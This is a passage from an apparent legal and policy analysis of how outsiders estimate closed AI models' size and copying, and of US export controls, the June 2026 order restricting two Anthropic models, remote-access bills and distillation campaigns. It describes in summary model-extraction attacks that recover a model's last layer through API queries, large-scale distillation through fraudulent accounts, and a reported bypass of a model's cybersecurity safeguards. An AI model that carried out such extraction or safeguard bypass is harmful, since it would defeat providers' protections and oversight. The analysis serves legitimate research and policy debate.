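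Some other checks need only the model's text output. Li also cites Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 services selling access to Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights. But that comparison requires a copy of the original weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

Li's questions can partly get around this, because related models make the same mistakes. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the obscure questions that both got wrong, while models from different companies rarely did so. An auditor could repeat the questions over time to check whether a provider has replaced its model. Model owners could also use shared errors as evidence of copying. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36% to 50% of its errors with models from four other developers, which Li considers consistent with training on other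 models' outputs. However, many of the comparisons rest on a few dozen shared errors or fewer, and models that refuse to answer more questions leave fewer errors to compare.

Reasoning is a further obstacle. Many recent models work through a problem in text before they answer, and the provider may hide that text. A model that reasons first could work out a word it had not memorised, so Nikolić had to exclude Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's o-series, whose reasoning users cannot switch off. The method therefore cannot measure some of the models that outsiders would most like to compare.

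OpenAI's 2024 change followed a private warning, but researchers are mostly inferring the industry's motives. Ellis and colleagues write that providers restricted their APIs "perhaps in response" to the 2024 papers. Nikolić suspects a commercial motive, because a known parameter count would let outsiders check what a model costs to run. Zhao and colleagues describe a general trade-off between protecting a model and preserving the quality of the service. Providers have an obvious reason to hide reasoning text, because competitors could train models on it. The case for hiding probabilities is weaker if doing so mainly protects a number that is of little use to competitors.

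### Who benefits from a size estimate

A competitor would learn very little from the current estimates. Li's range for GPT-5.5 spans a factor of ten, and it doesn't include anything about the training data or methods, which a rival would need much more. Competitors can already download open models with more than a trillion parameters. They can also estimate a closed model's size from its speed and price, though Li puts the uncertainty at a factor of two or more. The case for treating such a range as technology under the EAR is even weaker than for an exact hidden dimension.

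The estimates are also an unreliable guide to a rival's strategy. Nikolić finds the same lower bound of 111 billion parameters for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and suggests that OpenAI may have stopped enlarging its models. But the bounds match because both models clearly beat the same 111-billion-parameter open model and did not clearly beat the next larger one, so their true sizes could be very different. Li's central estimates are 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 trillion for GPT-5.4, with overlapping ranges.

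Nikolić argues that users need to know a model's size to judge its price and to tell whether it performs well because of better training or because it is bigger. The second point matters to researchers, but most customers can compare prices and test the answers' quality themselves. They have more reason to worry that a provider will quietly switch them to a smaller model. A relative comparison is enough to detect a switch to a much smaller model, and when Nikolić's test identified one of two standard open models as larger, it was right about 90% of the time.

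Auditors and regulators stand to gain the most, because even a loose lower bound can contradict a false statement, such as a claim that a model has 200 billion parameters when the lower bound is 433 billion. A regulator with the power to demand the true figure could use such tests as an inexpensive check on the reply. But a lower bound cannot show that a company has overstated a model's size. A provider could also defeat the tests by training the model to refuse the questions or to forget famous texts, and Nikolić's method assumes that none has done so.

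## The 2025 US export control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put AI model weights on its control list for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, deals mostly with advanced chips, but it also created classification 4E091, which covers the weights of the most powerful closed models. This entry is more relevant to extraction research than any earlier one on the list, because a researcher who recovers part of such a model holds some of the weights that BIS wanted to keep from spreading. BIS stopped enforcing the rule before anyone had to comply with it, but did not repeal it at the time.

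### What 4E091 covers

The entry covers the "parameters" of a model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". BIS defines a parameter as "any value learned during training", such as a weight. Operations are the mathematical steps in the original training and in any later training, but not in collecting the data. In BIS's worked example, a simple network needs six operations per parameter for each item of training data: two to process the item and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For *N* parameters and *D* items, the total is

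*operations = 6ND*

By this formula, training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than the threshold. BIS regarded computation as a reasonable stand-in for a model's abilities. It chose 10²⁶ because the weights of models below that level were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models.

The threshold rises as open models improve. 4E091 exempts any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would be exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal a closed model when a better one is free to download. The exemption does not depend on who published the open model, so a Chinese company's release could loosen the US controls on American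 developers.

Sending covered weights to any country requires a licence. By default, BIS refuses applications for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. As an exception, organisations from the partner countries can receive weights without a licence if they keep them in a highly secure facility outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

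The control extends to some models trained abroad. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that foreign-made weights are subject to the EAR if the equipment that produced them is itself subject to the EAR and falls under certain entries for advanced chips and computers. The model remains subject to the EAR even if it is later fine-tuned on other equipment. BIS argued that dangerous weights made with US technology are equally dangerous wherever the training took place.

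A technical note extends the control to some distilled models. If more than a tenth of a model's training uses unpublished data from one closed model, the developer must add the closed model's training operations to the new model's total. Suppose a competitor uses 10²⁴ operations to train a copy on the unpublished answers of a model that took 2 × 10²⁶. The copy counts as a model of more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations, although the competitor performed less than 1% of them, so it would be a 4E091 item unless the competitor published its weights.

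BIS placed no new restrictions on using models through an API. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the rule, mentions extraction only in the security conditions for data centres. Operators that store covered weights must limit how quickly information can leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator may offer only a narrow API, secured "to prevent model extraction attacks". These conditions apply to operators and do not forbid customers from attempting extraction.

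### Why BIS left open weights alone

4E091 does not apply to published weights, because published information is outside the EAR. BIS also gave policy reasons for not controlling open weights. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups use them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies have built leading translation software on them. Governments and independent researchers can also examine open models for dangers.

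BIS said the government would keep monitoring these risks, but the next administration has so far shown a similar preference. Tech Brew reported in August 2026 that the White House's unpublished framework for voluntary AI reviews also leaves out open-weight models.

BIS was thinking of developers who release their own models, and only some of its reasons apply to an outsider who publishes part of a closed model. Independent researchers would benefit in both cases. But a closed model covered by 4E091 is by definition more advanced than the open ones, so BIS could not dismiss the risk by arguing that the model is relatively weak.

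### Unenforced but still in force

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. But an agency normally has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one, and BIS had not done so.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act. This law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, so that Congress has a chance to reject them. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026), GAO concluded that there was nothing to send yet for the rescission, because it was only a plan. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce was final and counted as a rule because it suspended licence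 requirements for everyone.

Commerce had argued that it was using its discretion over enforcement. GAO accepted that agencies may set priorities, but found that Commerce was acting "as if the rule were already rescinded". GAO contrasted this with the Education Department's one-year pause in penalties for missed student loan payments, during which borrowers still owed the money. It concluded that Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress first, and that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce formally repeals it.

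The decision did not restart enforcement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO confirmed that BIS had never submitted the announcement. The firm advises exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. An exporter could argue in its defence that it relied on the announcement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) lists a planned regulation called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS had still not issued it by mid-2026, but planned to do so by the end of the fiscal year in September. AGORA already labels the framework "defunct", although at that point it was defunct in practice but not in law.

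A formal repeal would remove 4E091 from the control list. It would not affect the exclusions for published information and fundamental research, which predate 4E091 and would also apply to a later control on weights.

### Is a recovered layer a controlled parameter?

Suppose that BIS is enforcing 4E091 and that a team at an American university recovers the last layer of a closed American model. The model was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and no open model is good enough to exempt it. The team writes a paper containing the method, the recovered layer and an estimate of the model's size. One author works in Brazil.

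The team may not know whether the model is covered. A size estimate gives it a rough value for *N*, but to estimate the number of training operations it also needs *D*, the amount of training data, which owners of closed models often keep secret. BIS seems to have assumed that the exporter would be the developer. The older models whose last layers Carlini and colleagues recovered in 2024 were certainly not covered. The larger of the two, babbage, has the same hidden dimension as an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, and a model of that size would need about 12 quadrillion tokens of training data to reach 10²⁶ operations.

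The recovered layer is probably a set of controlled parameters. BIS's definition covers "any value" that a model learns, with no minimum number and no requirement that the values make up a working model. This wording makes it hard to argue that a single layer is exempt. The team could still argue that BIS wanted to stop adversaries from running powerful models, which nobody can do with one layer, and that is a good reason for BIS to grant a licence or narrow the definition.

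A better objection is that the 2024 method recovers a layer only up to an unknown transformation, so the team's numbers are mixtures of the values the model learned. However, they would work just as well as the real layer if someone adjusted the rest of the model to match. If such a transformation were enough to escape the control, a smuggler could apply one to a complete set of weights and export them freely. BIS would probably not accept that, and its provision on foreign-made models already covers weights modified by quantisation. The entry does not mention partial or transformed weights, though, so this remains an interpretation.

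The same reasoning applies to the signature that Finlayson and colleagues proposed for identifying models, because it contains exactly the same information as a last layer recovered up to symmetries. An auditor who stores a covered model's signature therefore probably also holds controlled parameters.

The size estimate is clearly not a parameter under 4E091. Engineers choose the hidden dimension and the number of layers before training, so the model does not learn them. BIS also concluded that an adversary who reverse-engineered a model's architecture could not use the model without its weights, which was one of the agency's reasons for controlling weights.

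### Sharing a draft with a foreign co-author

Without an exclusion, sending the layer to Brazil would need a licence that BIS would presumably refuse. A co-author in Germany could in theory receive it without a licence, but only in a facility that met federal high-security standards, with no windows in the server area. Even discussing the layer with a visiting foreign student in the American laboratory could be a problem, because the rule lets organisations from the United States and its partners share covered weights with foreign "permanent regular employees", which may not include such a student.

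The exclusions remove these difficulties as long as the team intends to publish the layer. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of its regulations, excludes from the controls a manuscript that the team sends to "domestic or foreign co-authors, editors, or reviewers" in any country, "with the intention that such information will be made publicly available if accepted". The provision also lists datasets and algorithms, so it can cover a file of recovered numbers as well as the paper.

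Before there is a manuscript, the team can rely on section 734.8, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It exempts information that "arises during, or results from, fundamental research and is intended to be published". The exemption still applies if the journal rejects the paper, because it depends on the intention to publish, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. BIS's guidance has long been similar. Official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) told researchers that they needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, unless an employer or sponsor had restricted its publication.

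The exclusions therefore clearly cover drafts, but only the material the team intends to publish. If the paper will describe the method but not the layer, the team cannot use the exclusions to send the layer to Brazil as background material.

### Publishing without the owner's consent

Under section 734.7, the layer counts as published, and so falls outside the EAR, once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This does not require consent from the owner or anyone else. 4E091 uses the same definition of "published".

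The separate US rules on arms exports show how a government can write a consent requirement. Centre Law Group's *Publication is not a Panacea* says that releasing controlled arms data may require the State Department's explicit authorisation, whereas the EAR generally exclude published software. According to Export Law Blog, one proposed definition for the arms rules would have denied public-domain status to anything released without government approval, but it did not require the owner's consent.

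The team's right to publish the layer in the first place is less certain. If the layer is subject to the EAR until it is published, posting it on a website that foreigners can read might itself be an unlicensed export. The team can answer that section 734.8 already protected the layer because it resulted from the team's research. A thief who copied the weights from the owner's servers could not make this argument. Other people might be free to share the stolen weights once the thief had posted them, but the thief could still have broken the law by sending them abroad first.

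The government's best reply would be that the layer existed before the team began, so it is not really a result of the research. It could compare the layer to a confidential blueprint that a company lends to a laboratory. Controlled technology that researchers receive for their work stays controlled, according to the University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* guidance for staff.

This comparison is weak because the owner sold the public only answers, and the team calculated the layer from them. If those answers amounted to a release of the weights, the owner would have been exporting controlled technology to every foreign customer, yet BIS said it was placing no new restrictions on API access. The layer is better interpreted as a research result, but sections 734.7 and 734.8 do not address information that researchers infer from someone else's secret.

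Apart from export law, the model's owner might also sue over its contract or trade secrets. A government that tried to block the paper would face the constitutional limits that courts developed in disputes over cryptography.

### Promising the owner to withhold a result

The 2024 disclosure went smoothly because the researchers agreed to keep some results secret at OpenAI's request. Under section 734.8, such a promise can make an uncontrolled research result a controlled item. Research counts as fundamental only if the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". Results count as intended for publication only "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" them. A result that someone decides to keep "restricted or proprietary" becomes subject to the EAR if it would otherwise fall within the regulations' scope.

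| What the team has agreed with the owner | Effect on the fundamental research exclusion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it warns the owner, but can publish whenever it likes | Applies to everything the team intends to publish | Clear from the text |
| To wait 90 days before publishing | Probably does not apply until the 90 days are over | Interpretation |
| Never to publish the layer | Does not apply to the layer | Clear from the text |
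| Never to publish the layer, but to publish the method | Probably still applies to the method | Interpretation |

The team could not easily keep the layer outside the export controls by treating the owner as a sponsor. A sponsor may check a paper for confidential information that it "furnished to the researchers", but the owner didn't furnish the layer. If the team claimed that the owner had, the team would concede the government's argument that the layer was controlled technology from the start.

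The words "to the extent" suggest that a promise about the layer does not affect the exclusion for the rest of the research. University compliance offices tend to be stricter. The University of Akron tells staff that research loses the exclusion if a contract requires them to safeguard the data it generates. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, likewise applies the exclusion only if researchers have accepted no restrictions on publication or access. A cautious university might therefore stop the team from discussing any of the project with foreign colleagues, even if the law does not require this. A provider's terms of service could cause the same problem if they restrict what customers may publish, although it is unclear whether clicking "accept" on standard terms counts as accepting a restriction on research.

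The 90-day wait is more awkward, because it is normal practice in computer security. Section 734.8 allows a temporary delay to protect a patent but does not mention giving a company time to fix a flaw. The exclusion applies again once a restriction has expired, which implies that the results may be subject to the EAR until then. Because the team intends to publish, it could argue that section 734.7 still protects its manuscript, but that section also requires that dissemination be unrestricted. A team that published immediately, before the owner could fix anything, would not have this problem.

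These problems would have made little difference in 2024, because Carlini and colleagues withheld only hidden dimensions, which 4E091 would not cover. A team studying a covered model could likewise stop before recovering the layer. It could also show that the attack works on an open model, or warn the owner and set its own publication date without committing to it. If the team has already recovered the layer and then agrees to withhold it, it could prevent later violations by deleting the recovered numbers. Earlier conversations with foreign colleagues were probably lawful if the team intended to publish at the time, because the regulation makes a result subject to the EAR only "once" someone decides to restrict it.

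BIS could solve most of this by adding a one-sentence exemption for "vulnerability disclosure" to 4E091. The neighbouring entry 4E001, which covers technology for computers and some hacking software, already has such an exemption in two of its three paragraphs.

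## The June 2026 order on access to two Anthropic models

Export controls on a closed model's weights still let foreign customers query the model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department went further by telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two most powerful models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether using a model through an API can be an export.

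### The order and its withdrawal

The order was an "is informed" letter, a type of company-specific notice that BIS had already used for chips. It covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacked some of its safeguards and was available only to a limited group of users. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

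The reported concern was that someone had found a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with cybersecurity tasks, although Anthropic considered the finding minor.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns diversion to foreign military intelligence.

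The second ground fits the order badly. As Harvard Law Review's essay points out, section 744.22 concerns a defined set of countries, but the order applied to all foreign nationals, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

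Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On June 26, a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30, Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

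In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads BIS, answered questions about the order at a House hearing (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter did not need their approval and that no interagency review had taken place. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that a centre elsewhere in Commerce was responsible for such assessments. When asked what would make other developers cooperate with the government's voluntary pre-release reviews of models, he replied that they now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

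Kessler's answer suggests that a future order could come just as quickly. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. A published rule would also have helped researchers, who could have planned their work around it. Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it.

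### Does answering a prompt release the model?

The order required a licence for exports, so it could restrict customers only if using a model counts as exporting something. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies three things the government might be trying to control, and they have very different consequences for a foreign researcher.

| What the government controls | When an export would occur | Effect on a foreign researcher |
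|---|---|---|
| The weights | When a foreign person receives them | Can query the model, but cannot handle its weights at the developer |
| Dangerous outputs | When the model gives a foreign person controlled information | Can query the model, but the provider may block some answers |
| Any use of the model | Whenever a foreign person uses it | Loses access |

The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt. A control on the weights alone would therefore affect few people other than the foreign employees who work with them. To reach customers inside the United States under the deemed-export rule, Commerce has to show that the model's replies release its technology.

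The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will base this argument on distillation. If training on a closed model's answers gives a foreign company much of what it would have gained by stealing the weights, the government can argue that access is equivalent to release. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities this way, so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss the risk in court.

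The essay gives three replies. The first draws on BIS's 2016 explanation that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A customer who could distill a model but has not done so has only potential access to the technology.

BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. In several opinions, BIS found that a company does not export software by hosting it on a US server for foreign users, provided they cannot download it or receive any code, software licence key or controlled technology. Users of Fable 5 likewise see its answers but not the program.

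The third reply is an analogy with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers the source code that programmers write but not object code, even though a skilled person can, slowly and with difficulty, reverse-engineer object code into something like the source. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release of source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers a release of the model.

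The comparison is stronger than it first looks, because someone with object code has the entire working program, while a model's customer has only some of its answers. But it helps only users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. The exception also reflects a specific choice in the regulation, not a general principle about reverse engineering.

Distillation is also poor evidence that replies "reveal" technology, the word used in the EAR's definition of release. The copy's developer produces new weights through separate training and need not learn anything about the original's weights or architecture. The government could answer that the replies are technology because the competitor used them to develop its model. But the EAR cover information necessary for development, and companies can train capable models without a rival's replies.

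The advisory opinions apply only if the foreign user receives no controlled technology, so they do not help a provider whose answers contain some. Overall, though, Commerce had the weaker case. It would have had to persuade a court that a service had become an export without any change in the regulations, while BIS still had contrary opinions on its website.

The government could not easily have used other powers instead. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services, so services can be regulated under the right authority. But the law behind those sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, protects "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. Commerce could also classify the models on its control list. In June the list still contained 4E091, the unenforced entry for model weights, but the letter did not rely on it. Morrison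 Foerster reports that BIS formally removed the entry on November 19, as part of its new rule on data centres. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category for items that BIS has not yet classified, to publish technical thresholds that would apply to every developer.

### Outputs as controlled technology

The government could avoid the argument about release by controlling the model's answers themselves. Rozenshtein notes that the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers an answer that helps someone build a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. The user has clearly received the answer, so the government would not need to show that it reveals the model's weights.

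Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly permits this, because the definitions depend on what the information is, not on who or what wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on arms-export rules, tested public models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category, even though the testers did not try to bypass its safeguards. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the results show only that models can produce such information, not how reliably they do so.

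The published-information exclusion would cover many answers, since models often repeat what is already public. Just Security's article gives three reasons why the exclusion would not cover all of them. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. Some of its training data may not meet the legal tests for public information, which are stricter in the arms-export rules than in the EAR. And an answer to one user's prompt is not available to the public just because anyone could have asked the same question.

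This theory does not explain the June order very well. As the Harvard Law Review essay objects, the letter named the two models but did not mention individual outputs or identify any controlled item those outputs would help someone make. Answers a model has not yet given are also only potentially accessible. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers.

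A control on outputs would hinder people who study models from the outside much less than a control on access would. Li estimates a model's size by asking it about obscure institutions, Nikolić does so by asking for the next word of *Hamlet*, and NightVision uses meaningless prompts. None of the answers would help anyone build a controlled item. But if a rule treated the model itself as the controlled item, the scores behind those answers might count as information about how to make it.

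If a user in China obtains controlled information from an American model, legal responsibility falls on the exporter, which the EAR define as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of the item. Just Security's article concludes that this is most plausibly the company that develops and runs the closed model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. The user is the recipient. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government does not have to prove intent or carelessness, and a company would not automatically avoid liability by showing that the user had tricked the model.

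The same reasoning would make the provider responsible if a foreign researcher recovered controlled weights through its API, and terms of service that forbid extraction might not protect it. This would be harsh on a company that was in effect the victim, but it follows from treating replies as exports and the company as the exporter.

### How an extraction paper could be used as evidence

The argument that potential access is not a release works only while extraction is hypothetical. If a team queries a closed model, recovers its last layer and publishes the result, the government can cite a case in which replies revealed part of the model. This would be better evidence for its position than distillation, because the recovered numbers come from the original model rather than from a copy that behaves like it.

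A size estimate would be much less useful to the government, since a parameter count probably is not technology at all. Even a recovered layer would justify only a limited control. The attack by Carlini and colleagues needed thousands of prompts and, in its original form, an API feature that OpenAI has since restricted. Such a paper shows only that many replies through one interface can reveal one layer, not that a single answer in a chat window reveals anything, so the natural remedy would be to restrict the interface or the number of queries. But the EAR's definition of release contains no minimum quantity, and the June letter did not distinguish between kinds of use.

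Foreign researchers could then read the paper anywhere in the world, including the recovered layer, because it would be published information, but they might be unable to query the model to check the result. The exclusions for published information and fundamental research protect what researchers find out and share. They do not give anyone a right to use a model whose weights remain unpublished. American researchers could also lose access if the provider could not tell which users were foreign, as happened with Anthropic in June.

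Providers would also have new reasons not to cooperate. In 2024, OpenAI gave permission for the attack and confirmed that the results were correct. A provider that did the same for a controlled model might be admitting to an unlicensed export. The provider would be safer refusing permission, especially to a team with foreign members, or asking the team to keep the result secret. A team that promised secrecy could lose the fundamental research exclusion.

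The June order suggests how this might happen, although it concerned a way around safeguards and not extraction. Mayer Brown, relying on public reports, writes that a US company told senior officials about a method that researchers had found. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Either way, a security finding led within days to everyone losing access to a model, including other security researchers. By contrast, the providers that Carlini and colleagues warned in 2024 had 90 days to respond, after which customers lost one feature of an API.

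Researchers should still report such flaws, because keeping quiet would leave the flaws for people with worse intentions to exploit. But they can no longer assume that a report can lead only to a repair.

### What happened to foreign researchers and customers

The order's clearest effect on researchers was at Anthropic, where it barred foreign staff from Mythos 5 for two weeks. The June 26 exemption ended that bar but did not cover Fable 5. Rozenshtein had warned that this kind of control could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and that it would make foreign talent harder to recruit in the long run.

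CEPA, a policy institute, concluded that the shutdown, which was meant to stop attackers, had hurt people who defend computer systems. Public accounts mostly describe businesses and security teams, and do not identify any academic extraction project that had to stop.

A university would have faced the same practical difficulties as a company. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the two models, including through other software that sends them prompts. A laboratory with a shared coding assistant might therefore have had to check whether the assistant used either model, even if no foreign student had an Anthropic account.

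Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company and Anthropic customer, sued after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. According to The Next Web (2026), it filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23, asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials.

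Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling in the case has been reported. The government could argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Commerce has expressly kept the option of reimposing the restrictions, which is a good reason for a court to consider whether Commerce had the power to impose them.

### Bills on remote access

Congress has been considering whether to give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed its version of the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

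The bill's supporters assumed BIS lacked this power. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority to do what it did in June. This helps Anthropic's customers but is not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already has.

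A separate bill with the same name, the US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), is much narrower.

| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is accessing the item | Any foreign person | The governments of certain countries, companies based there and people under those governments' jurisdiction |
| What they are accessing | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
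| How they are accessing it | Any network connection, including the internet | A cloud infrastructure service |
| Where they are | Anywhere other than the item's location | Outside the United States and away from the item |
| Risk that Commerce must find | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |

The House bill would largely settle the question for future orders. If a closed model is an item under US export jurisdiction, Commerce could regulate a foreign person's use of it over the internet without showing that the replies release anything. This would include a foreign student in Boston who queries a server in Virginia. The bill would let Commerce regulate both accessing a model and providing access to it, so a regulation could bind the researcher directly.

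The House bill's supporters may not have intended it to reach so far. They talked mostly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, and one cosponsor, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill covered "foreign persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That phrase appears in the Senate bill, but the House bill's definition refers only to "a foreign person".

The Senate bill would probably not cover ordinary use of a closed model. Cloud infrastructure means rented processors, storage and similar resources on which customers run their own software, whereas a model API provides finished software. The control list also no longer has an entry for model weights. The bill's examples of serious risks include some offensive cyber operations but exclude defensive work such as reporting vulnerabilities. The bill would expire after ten years.

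A third proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes it as a response to foreign companies that rent computing power they cannot buy. The bill would not specify whether a model's replies are exports.

BIS's November rule on data centres also leaves this undecided, because it controls advanced chips and how data centres use them, not the closed models that run on them. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule covers data centres that already have their chips if they begin to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries, and that centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but does not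 entirely overturn it.

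## Distillation campaigns and the US bills on model extraction attacks

Two bills in Congress would penalise foreigners who extract the capabilities of closed American models to build their own, whereas the June order restricted a company that owned closed models. The sponsors want to stop large-scale distillation by Chinese companies, but the bills' definition of extraction also covers a foreign academic who trains a small model on a chatbot's answers when the provider's terms forbid it.

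### The campaigns and the official responses

In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that outsiders were distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from a US think tank. Anthropic blamed the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from another think tank, cites an outside estimate that the exchanges Anthropic counted contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts.

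The White House responded on April 23 with a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which it accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". As Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains, the White House promised to share information with American companies, develop defences with them and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable, but it imposed no penalties. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, TechRadar reported. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

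On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but describe it as the "critical core" of these companies' development.

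Chinese officials have also defended distillation itself, reportedly calling it a standard technique in talks in July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). This does not defend distilling a model without its owner's permission.

Observers disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China concludes that much of the country's apparent progress depends on distillation. Reuters quotes a US official who considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but also two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who signed NSTM-4, argued that the distilled models' abilities might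 not last.

CNAS favours a strong response but explains why nobody can directly measure how much distillation improves a Chinese model. An analyst would have to train the model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the Chinese company has. The public evidence is therefore much better on the size of the campaigns than on what they achieved.

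### What counts as a model extraction attack

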